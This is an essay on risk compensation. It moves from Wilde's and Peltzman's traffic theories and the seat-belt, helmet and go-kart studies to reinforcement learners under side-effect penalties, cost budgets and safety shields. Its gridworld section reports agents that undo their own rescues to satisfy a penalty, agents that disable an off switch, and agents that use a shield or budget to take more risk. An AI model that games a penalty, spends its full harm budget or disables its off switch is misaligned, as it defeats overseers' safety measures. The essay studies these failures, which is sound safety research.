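In the encyclopaedia's hypothetical example, cigarettes become half as deadly. Smokers then smoke twice as much, so each runs the same risk as before. Fewer people quit and more start, so deaths from smoking rise. People then cut back on other unhealthy habits until total deaths from lifestyle are roughly what they were. Wilde's theory is about this total, so a single activity can become safer or more dangerous without contradicting it.

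The standard example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Accidents fell sharply at first, although the change should have made driving more dangerous. Vrolix reports that the rate returned to its previous level within about a year. Wilde argues that the roads had seemed more dangerous than they were, and that drivers relaxed once they realised this.

If the theory is right, the only lasting way to reduce accidents is to lower the target. The encyclopaedia lists four ways to do this: reduce the benefits of risky behaviour, increase its drawbacks, increase the benefits of safe behaviour, or reduce its drawbacks. It favours paying people for accident-free work, though it notes that, as a side effect, workers stop reporting minor accidents. The bonus then removes some of the harm from the company's records without preventing it.

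Vrolix plots Peltzman's and Wilde's models on the same diagram, with the probability of death on the horizontal axis and driving intensity on the vertical axis. A safety device tilts the line of available combinations upwards. In Peltzman's model, the driver may end up anywhere along a stretch of the new line. In Wilde's, the driver moves straight up from the old position, driving more intensely at the same risk. A protection would therefore refute Wilde's model but not Peltzman's if people knew about it, it left their motivation unchanged, and it permanently reduced accidents per hour or per head.

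### Objections to a fixed target

Nobody has found a way to measure the target level of risk. In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams considers the theory plausible but untestable for this reason, and adds that there is no single index of accident losses either.

Without an index, the same result can support Wilde or go against him, depending on whether we count crashes or harm. One study randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The ILO Encyclopaedia counts it in Wilde's favour because the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* counts it as a partial offset because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented.

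Wilde's best answer on measurement is indirect. *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* presents evidence from seven countries that road deaths per head rise and fall with the economy. Wilde takes this to mean that the target level of risk moves, since people accept more risk when driving brings them more money and pleasure. Evans's chapter reports a similar pattern in the United States, where the percentage change in road deaths is about two thirds of the percentage change in industrial production. But people may also make more optional trips in good years, and these may be more dangerous than driving to work, so we can't tell from the link with the economy which explanation is correct.

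Evans also argues that actual risks differ far too much for drivers to be holding them constant. Deaths per mile were over 800% higher on one class of American rural road than on urban interstates, and over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. Wilde's defenders reply that the theory is about risk per hour or per head, and that people on better roads cover more miles in an hour. This distinction is reasonable, but it can't explain so large a difference, because the risk per hour would be equal only if drivers on the interstates went more than nine times as fast as drivers on the rural roads.

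Accidents per head offer a stronger defence of Wilde's theory. According to the encyclopaedia, they showed no downward trend over the twentieth century once Wilde had allowed for periods of high unemployment, even though accidents per kilometre fell a great deal. People drove more as driving became safer, but they had many other reasons to do so, such as higher incomes, so the flat trend doesn't show that safer roads caused the extra driving.

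Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis*, answered seven cases that Evans had presented as a definitive refutation of risk homeostasis. He argued that all seven had other explanations compatible with the theory. One, he said, relied on faulty data, another ignored changes in the economy, and another left out exposure to traffic. He granted that rebutting a refutation doesn't show that a theory is true, and asked for controlled field experiments in place of old accident statistics, which people can argue over indefinitely.

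Evans replied that the theory had changed with each round of criticism until it had no observable consequences left, and this objection has some merit. Wilde can attribute a lasting drop in accidents to slow feedback or to drivers misjudging the risk. He can also argue that drivers responded in a way the study didn't measure. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, notes that people in Wilde's model can respond through three kinds of choice, and adjusting how they behave within the activity is only one of them, so a study that finds no change in speed does not rule out a response. Each of these allowances is sensible on its own, but together they make the theory very difficult to test.

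The encyclopaedia defines the target as the level of risk at which people expect the greatest overall benefit. By that definition, a device that makes speed safer should change the target, because it changes the balance of harms and benefits. Wilde's driver then behaves like Peltzman's, and there is no reason to expect a complete offset. The theory can predict one only if the target stays the same when protection improves.

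Drivers could also offset a protection without having a target or weighing up costs and benefits. Evans describes the zero-risk model of the Finnish researchers Näätänen and Summala, in which drivers try to feel no risk. They take a bend at a speed that seems to leave a safe margin. Each time nothing goes wrong, they become more confident, and they gradually drive faster. Better tyres or a better road surface raises the speed that seems safe, so drivers speed up. Summala recommended enforced speed limits because drivers can't find the safe speed by trial and error when an error may kill them.

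### A price and a cap

An example with invented numbers shows why a target matters. Let $x$ be how intensely someone acts, such as how fast they drive. Their benefit is $12x - 2x^2$, which grows until $x = 3$ and then shrinks. The expected harm is $Lx^2/2$, where $L$ measures how dangerous the activity is. A new protection cuts $L$ from 2 to 1.

Suppose first that the actor pays a price for harm, with each unit of expected harm cancelling one unit of benefit. The actor then maximises

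$$12x - 2x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}Lx^2$$

which peaks at $x = 12/(4+L)$. Before the protection, $x$ is 2 and the harm is 4. If the actor carried on at 2, the protection would halve the harm to 2. But the best choice is now 2.4, and the harm is 2.88. The protection should have removed 2 units of harm and it removed 1.12, so the offset share is 0.88/2, or 44%.

Now suppose the actor instead has a budget that lets it cause expected harm of up to 4 without paying. Before the protection, the budget allows $x = 2$, the same intensity as under the price. Afterwards, it allows $x = \sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. The actor still gains from more intensity at that point, so it uses the whole budget and the expected harm returns to 4.

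| Situation | Intensity | Expected harm | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the protection | 2 | 4 | – |
| Protection added, actor doesn't notice | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Protection added, harm priced | 2.4 | 2.88 | 44% |
| Protection added, harm capped at 4 | 2.83 | 4 | 100% |

Even a capped actor eventually gains nothing from taking more risk. The benefit stops growing at $x = 3$, where the harm is $4.5L$. Once $L$ falls below about 0.89, this is below the cap of 4, so the cap no longer affects what the actor does. If a further improvement cuts $L$ to 0.5, the actor stays at $x = 3$ and the harm falls to 2.25.

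Wilde's driver resembles the capped actor as long as the cap binds. Below that point, the driver would keep looking for more risk to reach a target level, whereas the capped actor has no need to use its whole budget.

Even with a price on harm, the actor's response can more than cancel a safety gain. Suppose the activity starts out much more dangerous, at $L = 8$. The actor who pays for harm is very cautious and chooses $x = 1$, which causes harm of 4. If a protection cuts $L$ to 4, the actor moves to 1.5 and the harm rises to 4.5. It would have fallen to 2 if the actor hadn't responded, so the offset share is 125%. When danger is the main thing keeping people away from an activity, making it safer can attract enough extra activity to increase the total harm. Henderson makes the equivalent point about shopping, where a price cut raises total spending only if demand is elastic, meaning that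 it responds strongly to price.

The actor's beliefs about the protection also matter. An actor who pays for harm and thinks $L$ has fallen from 2 to 1, when it is still 2, moves to 2.4 and causes harm of 5.76 instead of 4. Vrolix describes a similar model by Klebelsberg, in which safety falls whenever people's sense of safety grows by more than their actual safety. The painted pedestrian crossings may be an example.

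A higher offset share doesn't always leave the actor worse off. Under the price, the protection raises the actor's net benefit from 12 to 14 if behaviour stays the same, and to 14.4 if the actor speeds up. Henderson made this point to Peltzman when Peltzman first presented his results, arguing that being able to drive more intensely is itself a benefit. That is fair for the driver, but a pedestrian shares the extra danger and gets none of the time saved.

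### Responses that add to safety

In all of these calculations, noticing better protection makes the actor bolder. Evans's feedback factor $f$, which is the offset share with its sign reversed, also allows for reactions that add to the benefit. These give a positive $f$, whereas in the priced example $f$ is −0.44. Across 24 comparisons, *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* finds reactions ranging from those that add to a measure's effect to those that reverse it.

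There is little evidence for positive values. When the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974, crash rates also fell on some roads that the limit didn't affect. Drivers may have kept their slower habits on those roads. But fuel was short and much else was changing at the time, so Evans isn't confident that the limit caused the fall. Similarly, a study in Alabama found that after the limit on some stretches of interstate rose to 65 in 1987, crashes that damaged property also increased on stretches where it had stayed at 55.

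A positive $f$ is possible in the priced example if the protection also makes the actor care more about harm, as fastening a belt might do by reminding a driver of crashes. But with $L$ at 1, the actor must weigh harm more than twice as heavily as before to bring $x$ below 2. A smaller increase would shrink the offset without reversing it. If the actor weighs harm three times as heavily, $x$ falls to 1.71 and the harm to 1.47, so $f$ is about 0.27.

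The same factor applies to changes that make travel more dangerous. In a crash between two small cars, a driver is 2.35 times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as in a crash between two large ones. But after Evans adjusted for the ages of the drivers, crashes between small cars caused 30% fewer deaths and injuries, relative to the number of cars registered, than crashes between large ones. The higher risk in a crash would by itself have raised harm by 135%, but harm was 30% lower, so $f$ is about −1.2. Some of this may be because people who like to drive fast choose larger and more powerful cars.

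### Budgets for reinforcement learners

The designer of a reinforcement learner decides whether to penalise harm at a fixed rate or limit the total. The side-effect penalty $\beta \cdot d$ uses a rate, $\beta$, fixed in advance. To limit the total, the designer can use a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a learner's task. It specifies the states, actions and rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost for each step, such as the expected harm, and a limit $b$ on the total cost.

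Let $\pi$ be a policy, a rule for choosing actions. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average and $J_c(\pi)$ is its average total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

The budget binds if the policy that would earn the most reward without a limit has a cost above $b$. An optimal policy then uses the whole budget. Suppose a cautious policy earns 10 at a cost of 2, a reckless one earns 20 at a cost of 10, and $b$ is 4. An agent that is always cautious leaves 2 units unused. If it is reckless in one run out of four, its average cost is 4 and its average reward rises to 12.5. In general, whenever an agent has some budget left and a policy with a higher reward exists, it can earn more by using that policy a little of the time.

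A safeguard that halves the harm from both policies, to 1 and 5, lets the agent be reckless in three runs out of four. Its average harm is still 4 and its reward rises to 17.5, so the safeguard has made the agent more productive but no safer. The average harm starts to fall only when the safeguard brings the harm from the reckless policy below 4. Because the limit applies to the average, it also doesn't protect against a single bad run, and each reckless run here still causes a harm of 5.

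The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the budget back into a price. The designer introduces a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big)$$

This looks like the side-effect penalty with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, but $\lambda$ changes during training. After each round, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates the price:

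$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - b)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent overspends, harm becomes more expensive. If it underspends, harm becomes cheaper.

In the earlier example with a cap of 4, a price of 1 holds the harm at the cap before the protection is added. Afterwards, the actor would cause harm of only 2.88 at that price, so the update lowers the price until the harm is back at 4, which happens at a price of about 0.24. (In other problems the price may have to end up higher than before.) Once the cap stops binding, the price is zero. The same thing can happen with an ordinary side-effect penalty. If the designer lowers $\beta$ after each new safeguard because the agent's measured impact has left room for more, the penalty works as a budget rather than a fixed price.

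The update rule works much like Wilde's thermostat, with $b$ as the set point. Here the designer specifies the set point and the algorithm adjusts towards it, whereas critics of Wilde could object that nobody had ever observed the one he proposed. We should expect a complete offset from a learner that has a binding budget and training good enough to find the optimal policy, even though a complete offset is a poor description of most of the traffic evidence. Real training may fall short of the optimum, and a learner can exceed its limit or settle below it.

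Whether a learner offsets a protection also depends on whether the protection lowers the measured cost. Suppose a shield blocks half of an agent's dangerous actions. If the designer counts only the harm that gets through, the measured cost halves, and the agent can attempt twice as many dangerous actions within the same budget. If the designer counts every attempt, blocked or not, the shield frees up no budget, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

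## Experiments with penalised and shielded learners

Between 2018 and 2022, several research groups tested learning agents in small simulated worlds where offsetting could occur. Some groups penalised the agents for side effects and checked whether the agents undid their own work. Others trained agents with a shield and then removed it.

### The vase experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested a tabular Q-learner in the vase world. This is a simple agent that keeps a table of its current estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the reward was 50 for taking the vase off the belt and 0 for moving. Over the first 9,000 episodes, the agent shifted gradually from random actions to those with the highest estimates, and for the last 1,000 it took only those.

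The researchers combined eight measures of deviation with the three baselines and ran each combination 20 times with different random seeds. For each combination, they tried eight values of the penalty scale $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a score hidden from the agent, which was 1 if the vase ended up safe and 0 if it broke.

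An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, almost always leaving the vase safe. With the inaction baseline and a penalty based on discounted reachability, which falls with the number of steps needed to reach a state, the same learner scored 0 because it put the vase back. The penalty therefore caused the fault. Tuning the penalty didn't help, since 0 was the best score from eight values of $\beta$.

None of the eight measures led to undoing with the starting-state or stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, five did. Two others avoided it because they do not count anything the agent can reverse. The last, a version of attainable utility that counts only losses, gave mixed results, probably because training had not fully converged.

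The penalty that led to undoing could be tiny. The discount was 0.99 per step. If the agent needs five extra steps to reach any state with a broken vase once the vase is safe, the reachability of those states falls by at most $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 0.05. At the smallest penalty scale, $\beta = 0.1$, the agent would lose no more than 0.005 per step, compared with a reward of 50. It still put the vase back, because it had nothing else to do and moving did not reduce its reward. If each move had reduced the reward by 1 and standing still had not, an agent with so small a side-effect penalty would have done better to leave the vase alone. The experiment therefore shows that a learner will respond to this incentive when nothing opposes it. How often an agent would gain by undoing in a realistic task depends on how much effort undoing takes.

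The same penalties were useful in other worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it will stay for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. The unpenalised agent scored 0 here, while relative reachability and attainable utility brought the score close to 1 with every baseline. Another world has an off switch that ends the episode early unless the agent disables it, which the designers don't want it to do. These are the results with the inaction baseline:

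| Measure of deviation | Rescued vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't return to baseline, discounted | Puts it back | Pushes it into the corner | Leaves it on |
| Can't return to baseline, undiscounted | Leaves it safe | Pushes it into the corner | Leaves it on |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Puts it back | Pushes it aside | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Puts it back | Pushes it aside | Leaves it on |
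| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Leaves it safe | Pushes it aside | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Puts it back | Pushes it aside | Leaves it on |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Mixed | Pushes it aside | Disables it |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Puts it back | Pushes it aside | Leaves it on |

No measure passed all three tests. An agent has more options when it is on than when it is off, so penalising only lost options gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. Penalising gains as well as losses gives it a reason, but also penalises it for as long as the vase is safe.

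### The same fault in planning agents

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) built their own version of the vase world, called Offset. The vase moves towards a wall, where it will disappear. The agent earns 1 for moving down twice, which pushes the vase out of danger. A hidden score subtracts 2 if the agent then puts the vase back, which lowers its total from 1 to −1.

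Two of the agents put the vase back, one with a relative reachability penalty and the other with an attainable utility penalty, both using the inaction baseline. An ordinary Q-learner without a penalty left the vase safe, as did agents with a stepwise attainable utility penalty.

The two agents that failed were planners. Turner and colleagues gave them a perfect model of the world, and the agents calculated the best plan over nine steps. Undoing was therefore not just an accident of training. Krakovna's learner found it by trial and error, but a planner can work it out in advance.

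The attainable utility agent with the inaction baseline passed the paper's other four tests. It avoided wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. A designer who had run only those four tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The stepwise version with a nine-step rollout passed all five tests, but the tests favoured it too. None of the five worlds includes a case like the open front door, where the agent should undo something it has done, so a stepwise agent could pass every test without showing its main weakness.

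### Larger worlds

These gridworlds have a few dozen states, few enough for an agent to learn about each one separately. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating or destroying cells to earn reward, and can easily wreck patterns of green cells that have nothing to do with its task. At the time, Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large.

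A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got attainable utility to work in SafeLife. The original method used up to 30 random goals, and learning how well the agent could do at each would have taken far too much data there. They used a single goal instead. A neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, and the penalty depended on how much an action changed the agent's ability to raise that number, compared with doing nothing for a step.

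The researchers tried the method on four tasks. The penalised agent's side effects were 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of those of an unpenalised agent trained with the same algorithm. It earned more reward than the unpenalised agent on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. When they made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

They also tested a cruder penalty on every difference from the starting state. It often protected the green cells better in worlds where little changed on its own, but the agent earned less reward. In a world where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

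SafeLife shows that a side-effect penalty can work outside a toy world, but we can't learn about undoing from this experiment. None of the agents had an inaction baseline, so none had the incentive that made the other agents return the vase. The side-effect score would also have missed undoing, because it compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. An agent that wrecked a pattern and rebuilt it in time would score the same as one that never touched it. If an agent finished its task and then reversed it, the score wouldn't change, because the tasks involved grey and red cells.

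*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, because earlier work had mostly used environments that an agent could solve with a lookup table.

In their 2020 follow-up, Krakovna and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They used a small neural network to estimate this reward in a puzzle too large for their exact method. In the puzzle, the agent collects coins and can get three boxes stuck against walls. Side effects fell from 3 per episode to about 1. None of their five worlds contained anything the agent could rescue and then put back, so they didn't test whether rewarding the finished state prevents the agent from undoing a rescue.

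The direct evidence of undoing comes from two gridworlds that researchers designed to provoke it. Both contain a single vase, so an agent can't counterbalance one effect with another, and it can't move the harm somewhere unmeasured. Each also has an exact "do nothing" action whose results can be predicted perfectly when calculating the penalty. An agent in a messier world would have to work with an estimated baseline, and we can't determine from these experiments whether errors in the estimate would make undoing more or less common.

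### Training behind a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested a shield in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes.

When the agent's snake approaches a crossing, the shield calculates the chance of a collision within the next 15 steps for each corridor the snake could take, assuming that the agent then plays as safely as it can. The shield blocks any corridor where this chance is above a threshold, usually 1%. If every corridor exceeds the threshold, it allows only the safest.

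The researchers trained one agent without a shield and three with a shield. Two of the shielded agents also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked, the same penalty as for losing a game. One of these two had the usual 1% threshold and the other a much looser 50%. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
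|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| 1% shield | 698 | 906 |
| 1% shield, loses 100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| 50% shield, loses 100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

How an agent had trained made little difference when the shield was on. With the shield off, the agent that had trained behind a plain shield won 172 fewer games than the one that had trained without a shield. Penalising agents for blocked actions closed less than half of that gap. Könighofer and colleagues saw the same general pattern on another map, with an agent that received a larger reward for eating apples and none for cutting off its rival.

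An agent without a shield crashes many times during training, loses 100 points each time, and learns which moves to avoid. An agent with the plain shield never crashes, so the rewards it receives contain no information about crashes. If it has to choose between a safe corridor and a deadly one after the shield is removed, it has not learned to tell them apart.

It is harder to explain why the penalties didn't work better, but the researchers suggest that timing may be the reason. The shield penalises the agent for entering a corridor that could lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent is also penalised for the final move that causes the crash. The shielded agent may also have had no practice at escaping dangerous positions, because the shield kept it out of them.

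During training, the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one because they lost fewer games. In an earlier test with a simpler learner, an agent that had trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, and an agent that had trained without it won 54. A designer who never intends to remove the shield may therefore have good reason to train with it.

### Removing the shield gradually

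*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of removing a shield during training, because a shield can be stricter than necessary. The experiments used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, such as reaching a door while avoiding a faster robot. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. Some agents lost the shield all at once after the first 1,000 episodes. For others, the probability of applying the shield fell gradually from 1 to 0.

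Agents that never had a shield broke the safety rules 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards, on average across the six tasks. Agents whose shield was removed suddenly broke them 1,867 times during training and 502 times afterwards. When the shield was removed gradually, agents broke them 27 times during training and 5 times afterwards. Agents that kept the shield never broke them.

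The figures from training make both sudden and gradual removal of the shield look safer than they are. Agents that lost the shield suddenly could break a rule in only 4,000 episodes, and they did so in about 47% of them, compared with 63% for agents that never had a shield. When the shield was removed gradually, it still blocked some dangerous actions during the removal. The figures from after training are a better guide, and they still strongly favour gradual removal.

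Carr and colleagues describe the agents whose shield was suddenly removed as too reliant on it. But these agents still did better than those that never had a shield, the opposite of the result in Snake. One likely reason is that the tasks were very hard to learn without help. In the task with the faster robot, an unshielded agent acting at random reaches the door about 1% of the time, so it rarely gets any reward to learn from. The shield kept agents alive long enough to find the goal. In Snake, the unshielded agent learned to play well without this help.

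The two studies also tested different things. Carr's agents kept learning after the shield was removed, so they had time to correct their mistakes, whereas Könighofer's agents played their test games with fixed policies and could not learn from crashes.

Removing the shield gradually lets an agent occasionally face the real consequences of a dangerous action, while the shield still prevents most of them. The fines in Snake replaced those consequences, and the agents learned less from them than from real crashes. This suggests that some real failures are useful in training, at least where failure does little harm. However, neither study compared fines with gradual removal in the same world, so the difference could also come from the tasks.

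### Missing caution and chosen risk

A driver who compensates for a seat belt knows that crashes are dangerous. The plain shielded agent in Snake had never learned this.

We would expect a driver to slow down if we told them that their seat belt was broken. The agent would have to learn caution from the beginning, even if it could tell that the shield was gone. Despite not having learned caution, no agent lost a game through a collision while the 1% shield was on, so the offset share for collisions was zero.

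One observation in the Snake study comes closer to risk compensation. The three shield-trained agents concentrated on cutting off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it, and paid less attention to collecting apples. A shield makes this tactic less risky because it blocks the moves most likely to end in a crash. However, the researchers had chosen the rewards to encourage this tactic, with 100 points for a win and 10 for an apple. They don't report how often the unshielded agent used it, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour was due to the shield.

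A proper test would start with an agent that had learned caution without a shield. Researchers would then add the shield, let the agent continue training, and count how often it tried something dangerous. Janssen's seat-belt experiment had a similar design, since his drivers didn't normally wear a belt. Könighofer and colleagues did the first half of this test when they gave a shield to the agent that had trained without one, and its wins rose from 870 to 913. But its policy was fixed by then, so it couldn't become bolder.

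The type of shield determines whether such a count is possible. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two types. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Only the post-shield leaves a record of what the agent would have done without it.

An agent could also take more risk without ever triggering the shield. A 1% threshold applies to each decision separately, so an agent that took a fresh 1% risk 50 times would have about a 40% chance of at least one accident. An agent has a reason to take risks up to the threshold whenever a riskier action earns more reward. This incentive didn't lead to any collisions in Snake. Researchers would need to record the calculated risk of every action, including those the shield allows, to find out whether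 agents move closer to the threshold over time.

Small worlds also make shields look more reliable than they may be elsewhere. To calculate the risk of an action, the designer needs a model of the world and a definition of what is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer released software that makes shields easier to use, but it handles only small numbers of states, and they demonstrated it in grids with lava and a patrolling opponent. In worlds like these, the shield's definition of danger covers every harm the designers care about, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would shift risk to a harm the shield overlooks.

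## Experiments and field studies on helmets and seat belts

Researchers can test whether protection makes people bolder by giving it to people who are used to going without and measuring what changes. Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, tried this with seat belts and a go-kart. He had 56 psychology students drive a five-horsepower kart around an oval clay track about 100 metres long. After two practice laps, they drove 15 laps, took a break and drove another 15. Streff randomly assigned them to four groups. One group wore a belt throughout, one never wore it, one put it on at the break and one took it off at the break. He told everyone to drive quickly but at a comfortable speed.

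In 1988, Streff and his supervisor, E. Scott Geller, published *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*, an experiment in which students drove laps with or without a seat belt. Over the first 15 laps, belted drivers were no faster than unbelted ones. Everybody sped up with practice, but the students who put the belt on at the break improved more than those who had worn it all along. Streff's variance figures imply a gap of roughly 4 percentage points, which he took as evidence of risk compensation.

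The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Drivers who put on a belt are best compared with drivers who continued without one, and the difference between those groups was small enough to be chance. The group that buckled up was also the slowest at the start, so it had the most room to improve, yet it was no faster than the others at the end. Drivers who took the belt off did not slow down but cut their lap times by 7%, the same as drivers who never wore one.

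In questionnaires after the first half, belted drivers rated their safety at 5.7 out of 7 and unbelted drivers at 5.2, a difference that could also be due to chance. But the students who wore a belt in the first half and not in the second rated the second half 0.8 points less safe. Streff concluded that people notice a belt mainly by contrast with not having one. If so, a study that compares wearers with a separate group of non-wearers may find no effect, because each group experiences only one condition.

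The clay track also exaggerated this contrast because its bumps kept the belt locked, so the drivers could feel it holding them, which rarely happens on a paved road. Two thirds of the students said they drove fast because it was fun. Streff had also timed them driving their own cars to the track, and these times barely correlated with their lap times. He doubted the effect would be strong enough to matter on ordinary roads.

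### The same drivers with and without a belt

In *Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers*, Levelt (1992) describes Janssen's Dutch motorway study. Janssen wanted habitual seat belt wearers and habitual non-wearers to drive both with and without a belt, but most of the wearers refused to take theirs off. So only the non-wearers drove the route both with and without a belt. Levelt puts its length at just over 100 kilometres. The speeds below are averages of each driver's median speed.

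| Drivers | Speed in km/h |
|---|---|
| Habitual wearers, with a belt | 109.4 |
| Habitual non-wearers, without a belt | 111.1 |
| Habitual non-wearers, with a belt | 112.3 |

Janssen found that non-wearers drove 1.2 km/h faster when they put on a belt than they had without it. If he had only measured people driving as they normally do, he would have compared the first two rows and found that belted drivers were 1.7 km/h slower, which could wrongly suggest that belts make people careful. That comparison mixes the effect of the belt with existing differences between wearers and non-wearers. Comparing drivers with themselves avoids this problem because the person stays the same.

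Nearly all research on protective equipment has a selection problem. Cautious people are more likely to choose protection, so wearers can look safer than non-wearers even if the equipment has made them bolder. In *Examining the Effects of Motorcyclist Risk Behavior and Protective Behavior*, Chonsalasin, Champahom and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,910 motorcyclists and found that riders who used more protective gear reported slightly fewer crashes. Gear mostly makes injuries less severe and does little to prevent a crash, so the most likely explanation is that careful riders choose to use more of it.

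Comparing the same drivers with and without a belt also has weaknesses. Drivers improve with practice, so the order of the drives affects the results, and Janssen had to correct for this. Drivers also know that the belt is what changed, and may guess what the experimenter is looking for.

Janssen followed the drivers in his study for a year. Some of the non-wearers promised to wear a seat belt from then on, and came back three times to repeat the tests. They drove faster and closer to the car in front than before. On a closed stretch of road, they also changed lanes at a higher speed and stopped nearer to an obstacle. The share of following gaps under half a second rose from 5.5% at the first test to 13.4% at the last. Among non-wearers who carried on without a belt, the share at the last test was 6.7%.

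The close following is the most worrying result, since it also endangers the people in the car ahead. The speed result is less solid, because the difference in speed between the new wearers and the non-wearers had disappeared by the final visit. The groups were small, and all the new wearers had previously chosen not to wear a belt, so the study doesn't show how more cautious drivers would respond. The new wearers also didn't report feeling any safer, which is a problem for the theory that they drove faster because they felt protected.

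Geller nonetheless wrote later in the safety magazine ISHN that research and personal experience had convinced him that risk compensation was real. He recalled throwing himself at other players in high-school football once he had a helmet and pads on. But he added that padded players still get hurt far less often than they would without the padding.

### A driving game with a hidden safety measure

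Before the road study, Janssen had used a computer game, also described by Levelt, to test whether people can respond to a small change in risk at all. In each round, a player chose a driving speed for the coming month. Driving slowly cost money because it meant more hours on the road, while driving fast made crashes more likely and more expensive. At the end, players received 1% of what they had earned in the game.

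After 100 rounds of the game, Janssen halved the chance of a crash at every speed. The players he told about the change sped up almost immediately, until their risk per hour was back at its old level. Among the players he didn't tell, risk fell by about 40% at first. They then gradually sped up, and in a longer version of the game their risk had returned to its old level after 200 more rounds.

So people can offset a protection that nobody has told them about, as long as they see the results often enough. This contradicts Hedlund's first rule of risk compensation, that people don't react to a safety measure they don't know is there. The rule probably holds better on the road than in the game. Each round of the game represented a month of driving with a single choice, so players crashed often enough to learn from it, whereas most real drivers go years without a crash.

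The complete offset looks like strong support for Wilde's target level of risk. However, Levelt points out that players who only wanted to earn as much as possible would have behaved in much the same way. A little algebra shows why. Let $A$ be the cost of an hour on the road, and let $kv^m$ be the expected cost of crashes per hour at speed $v$, with $m$ greater than 1. The time needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to $1/v$, so the player wants to minimise

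$$\frac{A + kv^m}{v}$$

The minimum is where

$$kv^m = \frac{A}{m-1}$$

The left side is the player's risk per hour. The right side doesn't contain $k$, so halving the danger doesn't change the player's final risk per hour. Even a player with no target returns to the old level, because of how crash costs rise with speed in this game. The experiment therefore can't be used to determine whether Wilde or Peltzman was right.

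The result here also depends on whether risk is measured per hour or per kilometre. In the game, the chance of a crash rose with the cube of speed, and the cost of a crash rose with the square. If this means that expected damage per kilometre rises with the fifth power of speed, the best response to the safety measure is to drive 12% faster. Risk per hour then stays the same, but risk per kilometre falls by about 11% because the player drives further each hour.

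The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much of the belt's benefit the belted drivers gave up on the motorway. They drove about 1% faster, which would raise expected damage by 5 or 6%. If a belt halves the harm, the driver's expected harm falls by 47% instead of 50%, so the offset share is only about 5%. This estimate leaves out their closer following, which could easily matter more than the speed.

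### Cycling downhill with and without a helmet

In a similar test in Norway, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had cyclists ride downhill with and without a helmet (*Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, 2011). Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it. The others rode at the same speed either way, and their ratings of the risk didn't change. Fyhri and Phillips found the same pattern in a later study, where everyone rode one-handed to make the helmet matter more.

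This is the reverse of the go-kart result, where putting the belt on seemed to have an effect and taking it off had none. The Norwegian researchers thought that habitual wearers feel safer in a helmet and use some of that safety to go faster. That is possible, but habitual wearers may also slow down without a helmet just because its absence feels strange, as they might without their usual gloves.

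If cyclists ride faster only once they are used to a helmet, new wearers should speed up over time. Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues (2016) tested this most directly in *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets*. They gave cyclists time to get used to a helmet and found no increase in speed. They only tested short-term habituation, so a change over several years remains possible.

### Free helmets in Bordeaux

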